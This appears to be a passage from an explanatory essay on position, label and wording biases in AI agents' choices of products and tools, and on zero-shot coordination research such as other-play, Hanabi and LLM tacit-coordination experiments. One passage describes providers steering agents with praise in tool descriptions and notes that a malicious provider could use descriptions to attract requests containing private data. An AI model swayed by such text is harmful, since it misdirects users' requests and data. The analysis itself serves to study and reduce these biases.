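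The researchers fitted a *conditional logit model*, which gives each product a score U that adds up the effects of its position, price, rating and other features:

P(product j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ).

If all eight products were identical, the fitted position effects would give these shares:

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
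| | Bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| | Bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| | Bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

Without a position effect, every share would be 12.5 percent. All three models favored the top row, but they preferred different columns, so no position was best for every agent. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Position effects also remained when the models received a plain ranked list instead of a web page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller could gain or lose sales when a model is updated, even if the product and the page stay the same.

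For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top was worth about as much as halving its price. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a much smaller effect when two products differed only in price. At equal prices, models nearly always chose the first product, but for price-sensitive models its position was worth at most 3.2 percent of the price, so it mostly served to break ties. Position was worth 14.0 percent for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80 percent for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, which hardly responded to price. The products in the mock shop differed in more ways, so more of those choices may have been close enough for position to affect them.

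Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort. Results from models with reasoning switched off, like those of Li and colleagues, may therefore overstate the bias of the same models when they reason at length.

Offers can also arrive one at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents message the agents of restaurants and contractors. In a test with three identical businesses, their order in the search results made little difference to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but across all the models tested, the first offer to arrive won 60 to 100 percent of the time. Taking the first of three identical offers saves time and does the customer no harm, but an agent that pays before the other offers arrive cannot know that they are identical. If agents behave this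 way, businesses have more reason to answer quickly than to improve what they sell.

### What users, providers and operators can lose

If five weather services return the same forecast at the same price and speed, a user loses nothing when the agent always calls the first one. If the services only seem equal, though, the agent could keep calling the slowest one. All five services in each *BiasBusters* group could answer the requests, but the study did not compare their speed, price or accuracy.

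Providers can lose revenue even when users are not harmed. Many charge per call, so a service that receives a tenth as many calls as its rival earns about a tenth as much at the same price. No provider is entitled to an equal share of the traffic, and a human buyer may also stay with one supplier. But when agents choose by position or wording, a provider may gain many customers by rewriting its description and none by making its service faster or more accurate, which in the long run is bad for users too.

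The incentive to advertise is strong. Wang estimated that praise multiplied a tool's odds of selection by GPT-5.4-nano by about 23. With two equal tools, this gives the following shares for one provider:

| | Rival uses no praise | Rival uses praise |
|---|---|---|
| Provider uses no praise | 50% | 4% |
| Provider uses praise | 96% | 50% |

A provider that uses praise gains 46 percentage points of the traffic, whether or not its rival does the same. That gain is worth 92 percent (46/50) of an equal share of the traffic, so praise is profitable unless it costs more than that. But if both providers use praise, each gets 50 percent of the traffic, the same as if neither had, and has paid for the extra text. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off. A marketplace can remove the incentive by hiding sales text from agents.

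The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, risks losing control of the choice. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels and showed each set in two orders. Five small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, picked whichever hotel came first in 88 to 100 percent of cases. Whoever orders the list could decide nearly all of these agents' bookings. Shuffling the list prevents this, but a provider can still influence the agent through a description. A malicious provider could use such a description to attract requests that contain private data, so an operator has reason to worry about these biases even if its users have not yet lost anything.

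### When a provider's name is evidence

An uneven split can be reasonable. Suppose two services have identical descriptions, but one comes from a company with a long record of reliability and the other from an unknown developer. An agent that prefers the known company is using relevant evidence. Swapping the names would change the evidence about each service, so the relabeling would not be arbitrary.

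It is harder to tell whether a model's preference for a name reflects such evidence. Kireyev estimated preferences for five hotel chains among the 23 models that did not simply choose by position. After accounting for price, star rating, reviews and several other features, 11 of the models preferred all five chains to a comparable independent hotel. Also accounting for neighborhood reduced the number to seven. Chains may offer a consistency that star ratings don't capture, which would justify some preference. But the models disagreed about which chains were better, and the average correlation between two models' preferences was only about 0.09. If they were all using good evidence about quality, they would probably agree more, although noisy estimates also lower the correlation.

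A name is weaker evidence when anyone can use it. Any provider can add "Trusted by OpenAI" to a description, but a marketplace can check who runs a server. Faghih and colleagues suggest giving agents information about how tools have performed, collected from other agents by a trusted third party or a shared system. An agent could then prefer a provider because its calls succeed more often, and ignore the claims in its description. Such a system should still send some calls to new tools, because they cannot build a track record if nobody uses them.

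Fixed choices also help reproducibility. A developer investigating a failed booking needs to know which tool the agent called and be able to repeat the request. Switching tools mid-task can also cause errors. If an agent creates a calendar entry with one service, it should normally use the same service to change it. An operator that chooses tools at random should therefore choose once per task and record the choice.

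### Four ways to break a tie

Suppose 1,000 agents each need to call one of five identical servers. If every agent sees the same list and picks the first server, that server receives all 1,000 calls. This choice is harmless when one agent makes it, but 1,000 agents could overload the server.

If each agent instead draws a server at random, each server receives 1,000 × 1/5 = 200 calls on average. The standard deviation is

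√(1,000 × 1/5 × 4/5) = 12.6.

Most servers will receive between 175 and 225 calls, and the busiest will receive about 216 on average. An ordinary program should make the random choice, since language models can be poor at picking evenly, as Grok 3 was with arbitrary labels.

The agents can also use their own numbers. If they are numbered from 1 to 1,000, each can divide its number by five and use the remainder to pick a server, so that each server receives exactly 200 calls. The agents are playing an *anti-coordination game*, in which players gain by choosing different options.

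| Rule | Calls to the five servers | Same choice when repeated? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 1,000, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes, if the list stays the same | Overload, and control by whoever orders the list |
| Random draw | About 200 each | Only if the program records the draw | Small imbalances |
| Agent number | Exactly 200 each | Yes | All agents must number the servers alike |
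| Asking the user | Depends on the answers | Yes, if the agent remembers the answer | Interrupts the user |

An agent that always picked the server whose name comes first alphabetically would make the same choice regardless of the order in which the servers were listed. But it would still send all 1,000 calls to one server, and providers would have a reason to choose names that begin with A.

Asking the user makes sense when the tools differ in ways the agent cannot weigh, for example when one service is cheaper but keeps personal data for longer. The user's answer may also settle later choices. Asking which of five identical weather servers to use would only waste the user's time.

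For routine calls, an operator can have a program turn each request's identification number into a server number with a *hash function*, a fixed calculation whose results look random. Calls then spread out about as evenly as with random draws, but a request repeated with the same number goes to the same server, as it would under a fixed rule.

Assignment by agent number gives the most even split, but only when the active agents' numbers are evenly spread. If only agents 5, 10, 15 and so on are working, they all have remainder 0 and call the same server. The agents also need to agree on which server each number refers to. If each agent numbers the servers from its own shuffled list, the calls are spread no more evenly than with independent random draws.

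## The lever game, where partners need shared labels

Agents that spread their calls over five servers need a common numbering to choose different servers, and agents that have to choose the same option need one even more. In a *coordination game*, players gain by choosing the same option. If all the options are equally good, only labels or positions can distinguish them, so an agent that ignores both, as invariance requires, has no way to settle on the same option as its partner.

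In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) use a game with ten levers to illustrate the problem. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the levers are numbered from 1 to 10 and both players see the same numbers. If both follow the rule "pull lever 1", they earn 1 point every time. Now suppose the levers are numbered in a separate random order for each player. One player's lever 1 is equally likely to be any of the other player's ten, so they match with probability 1/10 whatever rules they follow.

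Invariance leads to the same result. An invariant agent must choose equally good levers with equal probability, as with the two identical vouchers, so two such agents pick the same lever with probability 10 × (1/10)² = 1/10.

### One lever that pays less

Hu and colleagues then lower the reward for one lever to 0.9 and leave the other nine at 1. If players without shared labels each pick one of the nine, they match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 on average. Only one lever pays 0.9, so both players can find it and earn 0.9 every time by pulling it. The reward is part of a lever's content, so this choice is also invariant.

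| | All ten levers pay 1 | Nine pay 1, one pays 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best average reward with shared labels | 1 | 1 |
| Best average reward without them | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Value of shared labels | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Lowering the reward for one lever makes players without shared labels nine times better off, because they can then tell that lever from the rest, but it doesn't help players who already share labels.

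Mixing the two strategies does not help. If each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, the average reward is

0.9p² + (1 − p)² / 9.

The expected reward is 0.9 when p = 1 and 0.11 when p = 0. At p = 0.5 it is only 0.25, because the players often fail to match. The odd lever would remain the best choice as long as it paid more than 1/9.

The idea is older than the lever game. In 1988 the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of how rational players choose between *equilibria*, combinations of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) explain in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this theory requires invariance to isomorphisms. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the players and options turns one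 into the other, and the theory must give such games the same solution, apart from the names.

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) give small examples in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*. Suppose two players are paid only if they choose the same option, and the three options pay each player 10, 10 and 9. Invariance requires each player to be equally likely to choose either 10. If both try for a 10, they match half the time and earn 5 on average, so they do better by choosing the 9. The same reasoning applies to labels for the players. Suppose the three options instead pay the two players 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 9. If nothing identifies either player as "player 1", the first two options are interchangeable, so both should choose the third, even though either of the others would give one player more and the other no less.

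### How people find focal points

Real options usually differ in some way that people notice. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association. Schelling called such an answer a focal point in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. It works through mutual expectations about "what the other expects him to expect to be expected to do", a phrase of Schelling's quoted in *On the Role of Non-equilibrium Focal Points as Coordination Devices* (Bosch-Domènech and Vriend, 2008).

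In *Rationality as Conformity*, Hosni and Paris (2005) distinguish two sources of such expectations. Suppose a man has to leave the car keys in his office for his wife to find. If there is a table by the door, he can rely on the shared habit of leaving such things there. If he has just moved in and there are only packing cases along the walls, he might choose the center of the carpet because it is the only spot that stands out. The 0.9 lever is like the center of the carpet because partners can find it without a shared habit.

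Faillo and colleagues cite experiments by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) as evidence that players often match when one option clearly stands out and the rewards are equal. The label that helps people match need not be the one they like best. Someone with no partner to match might prefer a smiling face to a sad one, but when only one label has negative associations, that label is often an effective focal point. A test of which label an agent picks by habit may therefore not predict which label it would use to match a partner.

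Focal points can fail when the players' interests conflict, since players don't match if both choose their own favorite or both defer to the other's. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that salient labels often led players to match when rewards were equal but lost much of their effect when rewards differed even slightly. In one game, University of Chicago students chose between the Sears Tower, a famous landmark, and the AT&T Building. Faillo and colleagues report that when each player earned slightly more at a different building, players matched no more often than they would by chance.

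Crawford and colleagues also used games with three slices of a pie, two of one color and one of another. The table shows what each slice paid the two players if both chose it, and how many players chose the slice whose color differed from the other two.

| Slices of the same color | Odd-colored slice | Chose the odd-colored slice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5, or 5 and 6 | 5 and 5 | 90% |
| 10 and 5, or 5 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 83% |
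| 6 and 5, or 5 and 6 | 7 and 5 | 29% |
| 6 and 7, or 7 and 6 | 7 and 5 | 7% |

The odd color was equally visible in all four games, but most players chose the oddly colored slice only when it paid both of them the same. In the third game they avoided it even though it paid the pair more in total than either of the other slices. Partners in the lever game always receive the same reward, so this problem does not arise there, but it could arise between two AI agents that work for different customers.

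The closest human test of the 0.9 lever had mixed results. Bardsley and colleagues (2010), whose work Faillo and colleagues review, offered players options such as four that paid 10 and one that paid 9. In Amsterdam large majorities chose the 9, but in Nottingham players spread their choices about evenly. If both partners choose evenly among the five options, their average reward is (4 × 10 + 9) / 25 = 1.96, compared with 9 if both choose the 9. The Amsterdam players also played other games in which the answer was the odd one out, which may have led them to look for it here. In their own experiment, Faillo and colleagues found that people were less likely to choose the unique option when both other options paid more.

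Lowering one reward can also help people match on a different option. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend started with a large grid in which 30 combinations of a row and a column paid each player 100, then lowered one of these rewards to 46, 87 or 99. The lowered reward could draw players to its own combination, or serve as a landmark that led them to a few nearby ones that still paid 100. The effect depended on how low the reward was and became much stronger when players had time to adjust their choices.

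When a game has both a salient label and a unique reward, following the label is better only if the label is very clear. Suppose the options pay 10, 10 and 9, and each player independently considers the same 10 more prominent with probability q. If both follow the label, they match with probability q² + (1 − q)². Faillo and colleagues calculate that this earns more on average than the certain 9 only if q is at least about 0.95. At q = 0.9, the players match 82 percent of the time and earn 8.2 on average.

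### Training agents with other-play

Developers often train cooperating agents by *self-play*, in which a program controls both players and improves them together. Self-play looks for the pair of policies, π₁ and π₂, that maximizes the players' average reward, J(π₁, π₂). In the lever game, one training run may produce a pair that picks lever 3, and another a pair that picks lever 7. Both pairs earn 1 point in training, but an agent from one pair earns nothing when it plays with an agent from the other.

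Hu and colleagues wanted agents that can work with unfamiliar partners from the first meeting, a task they call *zero-shot coordination*. Their method, *other-play*, maximizes

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where E is the average over random relabelings φ that leave the rules and rewards of the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ can rearrange the nine levers that pay 1, but it must leave the 0.9 lever where it is. If both policies are "pull lever 3", φ turns the partner's choice into a random one among the nine, and the average reward is 1/9. If both are "pull the 0.9 lever", φ changes nothing, and the reward is 0.9.

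The training program gives each agent its own random relabeling at the start of every game. These relabelings have to be independent, because if both agents received the same one, "lever 3" would still refer to the same lever for both, and they would learn to match on it as they do in self-play. With independent relabelings, an agent can still habitually pull the lever it sees as number 3, but its partner sees that lever under a random number. The agents therefore learn to rely on features that survive relabeling, such as the size of the reward.

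In 30 training runs, other-play agents chose the 0.9 lever and matched agents from other runs. Self-play agents earned 1 point with their training partners but failed with partners from other runs.

Hu and colleagues then studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players try to build five colored stacks in numerical order, for up to 25 points. They use a limited number of hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain color or number. Renaming the colors leaves the game unchanged, so φ can be any of the 5! = 120 ways to rearrange them.

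The researchers added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading learning method for Hanabi. They also tested it with an extra training task in which agents predict whether a card is ready to play or safe to discard. For each method, they trained 12 agents with different networks and random seeds. The table gives average scores.

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained agents |
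|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, prediction task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained with other-play scored almost as well with their training partners as agents trained without it, and much better with strangers. Without other-play, agents developed private codes. In one pair of SAD agents, one player hinted at a certain color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

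The prediction task alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, so arbitrary color codes were not the only problem. Other-play also can't remove codes that treat all colors alike, because rearranging the colors does not disrupt them. One agent trained with it used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", and a partner who has not learned that code will misunderstand the hint.

People also did better with an other-play agent. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with it and one with a self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 percent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 percent with the self-play agent. Hu and colleagues had downloaded the self-play agent from an earlier project, so the agents may have differed in other ways, and this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of other-play.

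### When other-play has several answers

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best method for designers who can agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this holds only if other-play has a single best policy, or if all its best policies work together.

They first formalized the task as the *label-free coordination problem*. Each designer receives a separately relabeled copy of the same game, trains a full team on it, and keeps one member. The kept members then play together. The goal is to find the learning algorithm that earns the highest average reward when all the designers use it.

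The counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled. Without shared labels, they can only pull at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again in the second round, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching to the other lever. After a mismatch, they pull at random again.

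| Policies in the pair | First round | Second round after a match | Second round after a mismatch | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both repeat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One repeats, one switches | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Partners match in the first round with probability one half, so the expected total for two repeaters is 0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Repeating and switching are equally good under other-play, and training runs produced both. If a designer's algorithm learns each half the time, the average across designers is (0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem may partly explain why SAD agents trained with other-play score more than eight points lower in Hanabi with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones.

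The designers can fix this by agreeing on a tie-break. Treutlein and colleagues tested a method in which each designer trains up to 32 policies, gives each a number and keeps the policy with the highest number. A neural network with fixed random weights computes the numbers from patterns in play, such as whether a player repeats an action, rather than from the labels. Since all designers use the same network, they tend to keep compatible policies. The researchers proved that other-play with a suitable tie-break solves the label-free coordination problem, and their method came close to the highest possible score in two test games.

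Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless consider this solution unsatisfactory. Zero-shot coordination was supposed to show how agents can work together without arbitrary prior agreements, and using a shared network with random weights requires such an agreement. Designers who can agree on that could just as well agree to "repeat after a match". They therefore conclude that the label-free coordination problem does not capture the purpose of zero-shot coordination.

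Some games have no natural tie-break. In another of their examples, one player has an extra task in the last round, so the players are no longer interchangeable. After a mismatch, they are sure to match if one changes levers and the other stays, but either player could be the one to change. If their designers disagree about which player should change, both change or both stay, and they miss again. Treutlein and colleagues think it would be more sensible for both to pull at random after a mismatch, but no optimal solution to the formal problem does that, because players earn more with an agreed rule.

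The researchers propose that designers share only general ideas about learning, and no code, parameters or random seeds. A common preference for simple rules might then lead all the designers to the rule of repeating a choice after a match. The researchers acknowledge that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague, which makes this version hard to state mathematically.

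### Using past choices instead of labels

In the two-round game, players who match can then refer to "the lever we both pulled". Crawford and Haller (1990) had studied this idea in *Learning How to Cooperate*, for games that the same players repeat many times. The players do not share names for the levers, but they can use what they saw in earlier rounds as a precedent.

Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, set out the rules that Crawford and Haller propose for two and three levers:

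- With two levers, pull at random until you match, then keep pulling the same lever (or alternate between the two).
- With three levers, pull at random in the first round. If you match, stay with that lever. If you don't, both move to the lever that neither of you pulled.

The three-lever rule works because a mismatch uses two levers and leaves exactly one unused. With two levers, a mismatch leaves none, and if both players switch, they mismatch again. The table shows the probability that players have matched at least once.

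| By the end of | Two levers | Three levers |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50% | 33% |
| Round 2 | 75% | 100% |
| Round 3 | 87.5% | 100% |

Having three levers instead of two hurts players who meet only once but helps those who meet again. Players average one failure before their first match with two levers and two thirds of a failure with three, because a mismatch with three leaves a single unused lever that both can choose next. With four levers, a mismatch leaves two unused levers, which the players cannot tell apart.

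Goyal and Janssen's main objection is that after a match with two levers, nothing in the game determines whether the players should stay or alternate. Both options are equally good if both players do the same. Even a long series of matches on one lever is consistent with a plan to change in the next round. Treutlein and colleagues later found the same conflict between repeating and switching in other-play. It doesn't arise with three levers, because the two levers the players didn't match on look alike, so "stay" is the only rule that both can follow.

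Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need some existing convention before they can learn a new one. Even following a precedent, such as "stay with the same lever", depends on a shared way of describing the levers. They imagine a player whose word "tottom" means the top lever before a certain round and the bottom lever from then on. If this player sticks with "tottom" and a partner sticks with "top", only the first player changes levers in that round, but each could accuse the other of changing. People rarely use words like "tottom", so the difficulty is mainly philosophical.

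Real players do not always find the best rule, even when there is only one. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence of optimal learning when the task was simple and players had little information, but irrelevant information and more complex tasks could prevent it.

### When labels are shared

Labels help players choose the same option only if each player sees the same labels on the same options and knows that the others do too. The same applies to positions. "Pull the top lever" doesn't work if each player sees the levers in a separate random order.

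An operator who shuffles the list separately for each agent to reduce position bias also stops the agents from using positions to coordinate. If the operator shuffles the list once and sends both agents the same order, they can still coordinate by choosing the first option.

Researchers can remove shared labels by shuffling the options separately for each player. Hosni and Paris suggest telling each player that the partner may see the rows and columns of a table in a different order. Faillo and colleagues decided against separate shuffles in their experiment, because a player choosing among 10, 10 and 9 would then have had only two meaningful choices, the 9 or a random 10.

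Players may also be unsure whether their lists agree. Suppose nine levers pay 1, one pays 0.9, and the two lists have the same order with probability s. Otherwise each list is in its own random order. If both players pull the highest lever on their list that pays 1, their average reward is

s + (1 − s) / 9.

This exceeds 0.9 only if s is above about 89 percent. When all ten levers pay 1, following the list is worthwhile at any s above zero, because otherwise the partners match one time in ten.

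The players need to know that their lists are identical. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same list, but Ben thinks someone has probably shuffled his, so he pulls the 0.9 lever to be safe. If Ann knows that the lists match and pulls the first lever on her list that pays 1, they earn nothing. Each player should use the list's order only if they expect the other to use it too. Two copies of a language model that receive the same prompt are in a similar position, since each needs a reason to believe that the other's options are in the same order.

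## Language models coordinating without communication

Unlike strangers at the levers, copies of a language model tend to answer the same question in the same way. This helps them choose the same option but makes it harder for them to choose different ones. Several experiments from 2026 measured both effects. When two models match, it is often hard to tell whether each worked out what the other would choose or both tend to pick the first item on a list.

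### Matching on days and prizes

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham in 2010. There are 14 questions from each city. One from Nottingham lists Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, each worth 10 points. The models answered under three instructions:

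- "Pick": choose any option and earn its points.
- "Guess": guess which option a partner chooses.
- "Coordinate": choose the same option as a partner who is trying to do the same.

The *coordination index* is the probability that two players drawn at random chose the same option. If n players answer and nⱼ of them choose option j, it is

CI = Σⱼ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose ten players each choose one of five options, and the options get 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 choices. The index is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 0.356. Multiplying by the number of options gives the *normalized* index, here 5 × 0.356 = 1.78. Random choice gives 1 on average, and complete agreement gives 5.

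The table shows the average normalized index for people, three 70-billion-parameter Llama models and two 72-billion-parameter Qwen models. The researchers pooled the answers within each model family.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, "pick" | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, "guess" | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, "coordinate" | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
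| Nottingham, "pick" | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, "guess" | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, "coordinate" | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models did about as well as people or better, but most of their agreement was already present when they were told only to "pick" and had no reason to match. In Nottingham, the instruction to coordinate raised the index by 0.98 for people and by 0.29 for Llama. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people clearly coordinated better than the models did in Nottingham. Models from the same family therefore match each other more easily than they match other models.

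Models and people also found different options obvious. Given a choice of champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, people overwhelmingly coordinated on money, while the models most often chose chocolate.

### Why more reasoning did not help

Aharon and colleagues tested two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Higher effort did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote elaborate arguments that ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled.

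A likely explanation is that these questions have no hidden answer to discover. Almost any option has some feature that makes it stand out, and a longer search finds more of these features. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. A model that cannot determine which feature will guide its partner's choice still has to answer, and may fall back on the first option. That works only if the partner's list is in the same order, and the prompt did not specify the partner's order.

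Another prompt, called "culture", told the models that they and their human partner were both from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), and asked them to choose what someone from there would like. With the instruction to coordinate, this raised Llama's index in Nottingham from 2.50 to 2.66 and Qwen's from 2.14 to 2.31. On the question about days, the models chose Saturday night nearly every time, as most people did when they had to match. The prompt changed both the cultural setting and the kind of partner, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It could also make a model rely too much on local history. At high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league.

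Models that score a high index with each other may still fail to match people. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people coordinated on Florida. The "culture" prompt did not help the models here. A prompt recommending the option most unlike the others led them to choose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, almost every time. The models then matched each other but would have failed to match most people. In a mixed group of people and GPT-oss-120B, the Nottingham index was 0.87 lower than for people alone, or 0.49 lower with the "culture" prompt.

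### How a habit can raise the index

Aharon and colleagues asked each question 30 times in each of three random orders to control for order effects. If they combined all 90 answers before computing the index, as their description suggests, a model that ignores the options can still score well. Take a model that always picks the first of five options. Two of its answers, drawn at random, come from the same order with probability 29/89 and then always match. Otherwise they match one time in five, on average. The expected normalized index is

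5 × (29/89 + 60/89 × 1/5) = 2.3.

That is higher than most of the model scores in the table. The models did not always pick the first option, but on the question about states they did so almost every time. So we cannot tell from the index alone how much of their agreement came from the content of the options.

The researchers could have largely solved this problem by using all five rotations equally often. Each option would then have come first equally often, and the same model would have scored just under 1. They could also have compared only answers given under different orders.

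### Copies in matching and anti-coordination games

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in about 53,000 one-round games. They told each model that the other players were running the same model, and the players could not communicate. In the two-player games, each copy saw a table of payoffs for two to ten actions and returned a probability for each action.

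The score compares the players' total payoff, a, with three benchmarks. O is the highest possible total, W is the lowest, and N is the total in an equilibrium, also called a *Nash equilibrium*. If there are several equilibria in which both players use the same strategy, N comes from the one with the lowest total. The score is

- (a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N
- (a − N) / (N − W) if a is below N.

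The score is 1 for the best total, 0 for the equilibrium and −1 for the worst total. Suppose two copies of a model each choose action A or B, and each earns 1 point if they match. If both toss a coin, they match half the time and earn 1 point in total on average, so the equilibrium total N is 1, the best total O is 2 and the worst total W is 0. If each copy chooses A with probability 0.9, they match 82 percent of the time and earn 1.64 on average, for a score of 0.64. If they instead earn points for choosing different actions, the same behavior earns 0.36 and scores −0.64.

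| Behavior | Matching game | Anti-coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both always choose A | 1 | −1 |
| Both choose A 90% of the time | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| Both toss a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses A, player 2 chooses B | −1 | 1 |

Two commercial models did best. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best total in five of seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four of the types, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma.

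The other eleven were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their results depended on the game. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in games that reward both players for cooperating. But in the anti-coordination game, several models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. In the two-action example, a score that low means the two players chose the same action more than 75 percent of the time, when they should have chosen different ones.

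The open-weight models also played in teams of two or three. With three actions to choose from, nearly all their scores were below zero, so success with one partner did not carry over to larger groups. The researchers left the commercial models out of the team games because of the cost.

### Did the copies know which player they were?

Player numbers could explain why the commercial models did well in anti-coordination games. If one copy knows it is player 1 and the other knows it is player 2, each can take the action with its own number. Sinishaw and colleagues write that they queried the copies "as Players 1 and 2", but they later write that the agents had no player index to break the tie. They do not print the full prompts, so it is unclear which numbers, if any, the copies saw.

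GPT-5.6 Luna's score suggests that the copies had some way to tell themselves apart. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that if two agents choose independently among K targets with the same probabilities, they pick different targets at most 1 − 1/K of the time. With two actions, that is half the time, which gives a score of 0 if both ways of differing pay the same. Unequal payoffs can raise the maximum score, but not above 0.5 if matching pays nothing. Yet Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination, averaged over games with different numbers of actions. The copies probably used a player number or their place in the payoff table. The smaller models may have had the same information and failed to use it.

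### Rotating the labels

Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination. Whether this works depends on whether both copies see the same rotation, which the paper does not specify. Suppose the copies choose among five options that pay the same:

| What the two copies see | Match rate if both pick the first option | Match rate if both pick Florida |
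|---|---|---|
| The same list in every game | 100% | 100% |
| A new order in each game, the same for both | 100% | 100% |
| A separate random order for each copy | 20% | 100% |

As in the lever game, only separate orders stop the habit from producing matches.

Showing each agent the options in a separate order can also make a test less realistic, because two copies that a company runs with the same prompt see the same list. Separate orders are more realistic if the agents come from different companies, since their lists may well differ. Reporting match rates for both shared and separate orders would show how much of the agents' success depends on having the same list.

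Even separate orders do not show whether the models thought about their partner, since both might pick Florida out of habit. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by asking 16 models and 301 people open questions, such as naming a city or a color, with no list to pick from. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match a partner's answer, and some had to differ from it. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

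| Pair | Any valid answer | Same answer wanted | Different answers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Agreement between copies rose by 14 points when they had to match, so the models adjusted to the task. For example, when asked for any positive number, their rate of answering 1 rose from 5.8 percent to 78.8 percent if they had to match. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy changed agreement by only about 2 points.

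These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at choosing different answers. Even the older ones did better when the researchers had each copy list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, which reduced agreement to 12 percent. Raising the temperature also made copies differ more often, but made them worse at matching.

### Agreeing on signals and roles

Models also have difficulty when they need a shared code. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it from behind a wall. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can turn a lamp on or leave it off for free, or pay 5 points to remove the wall. If Bob interprets the lamp as Alice intends with probability q, using it earns

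10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10,

while removing the wall earns a certain 10 − 5 = 5. The lamp is therefore better only if q is above 75 percent.

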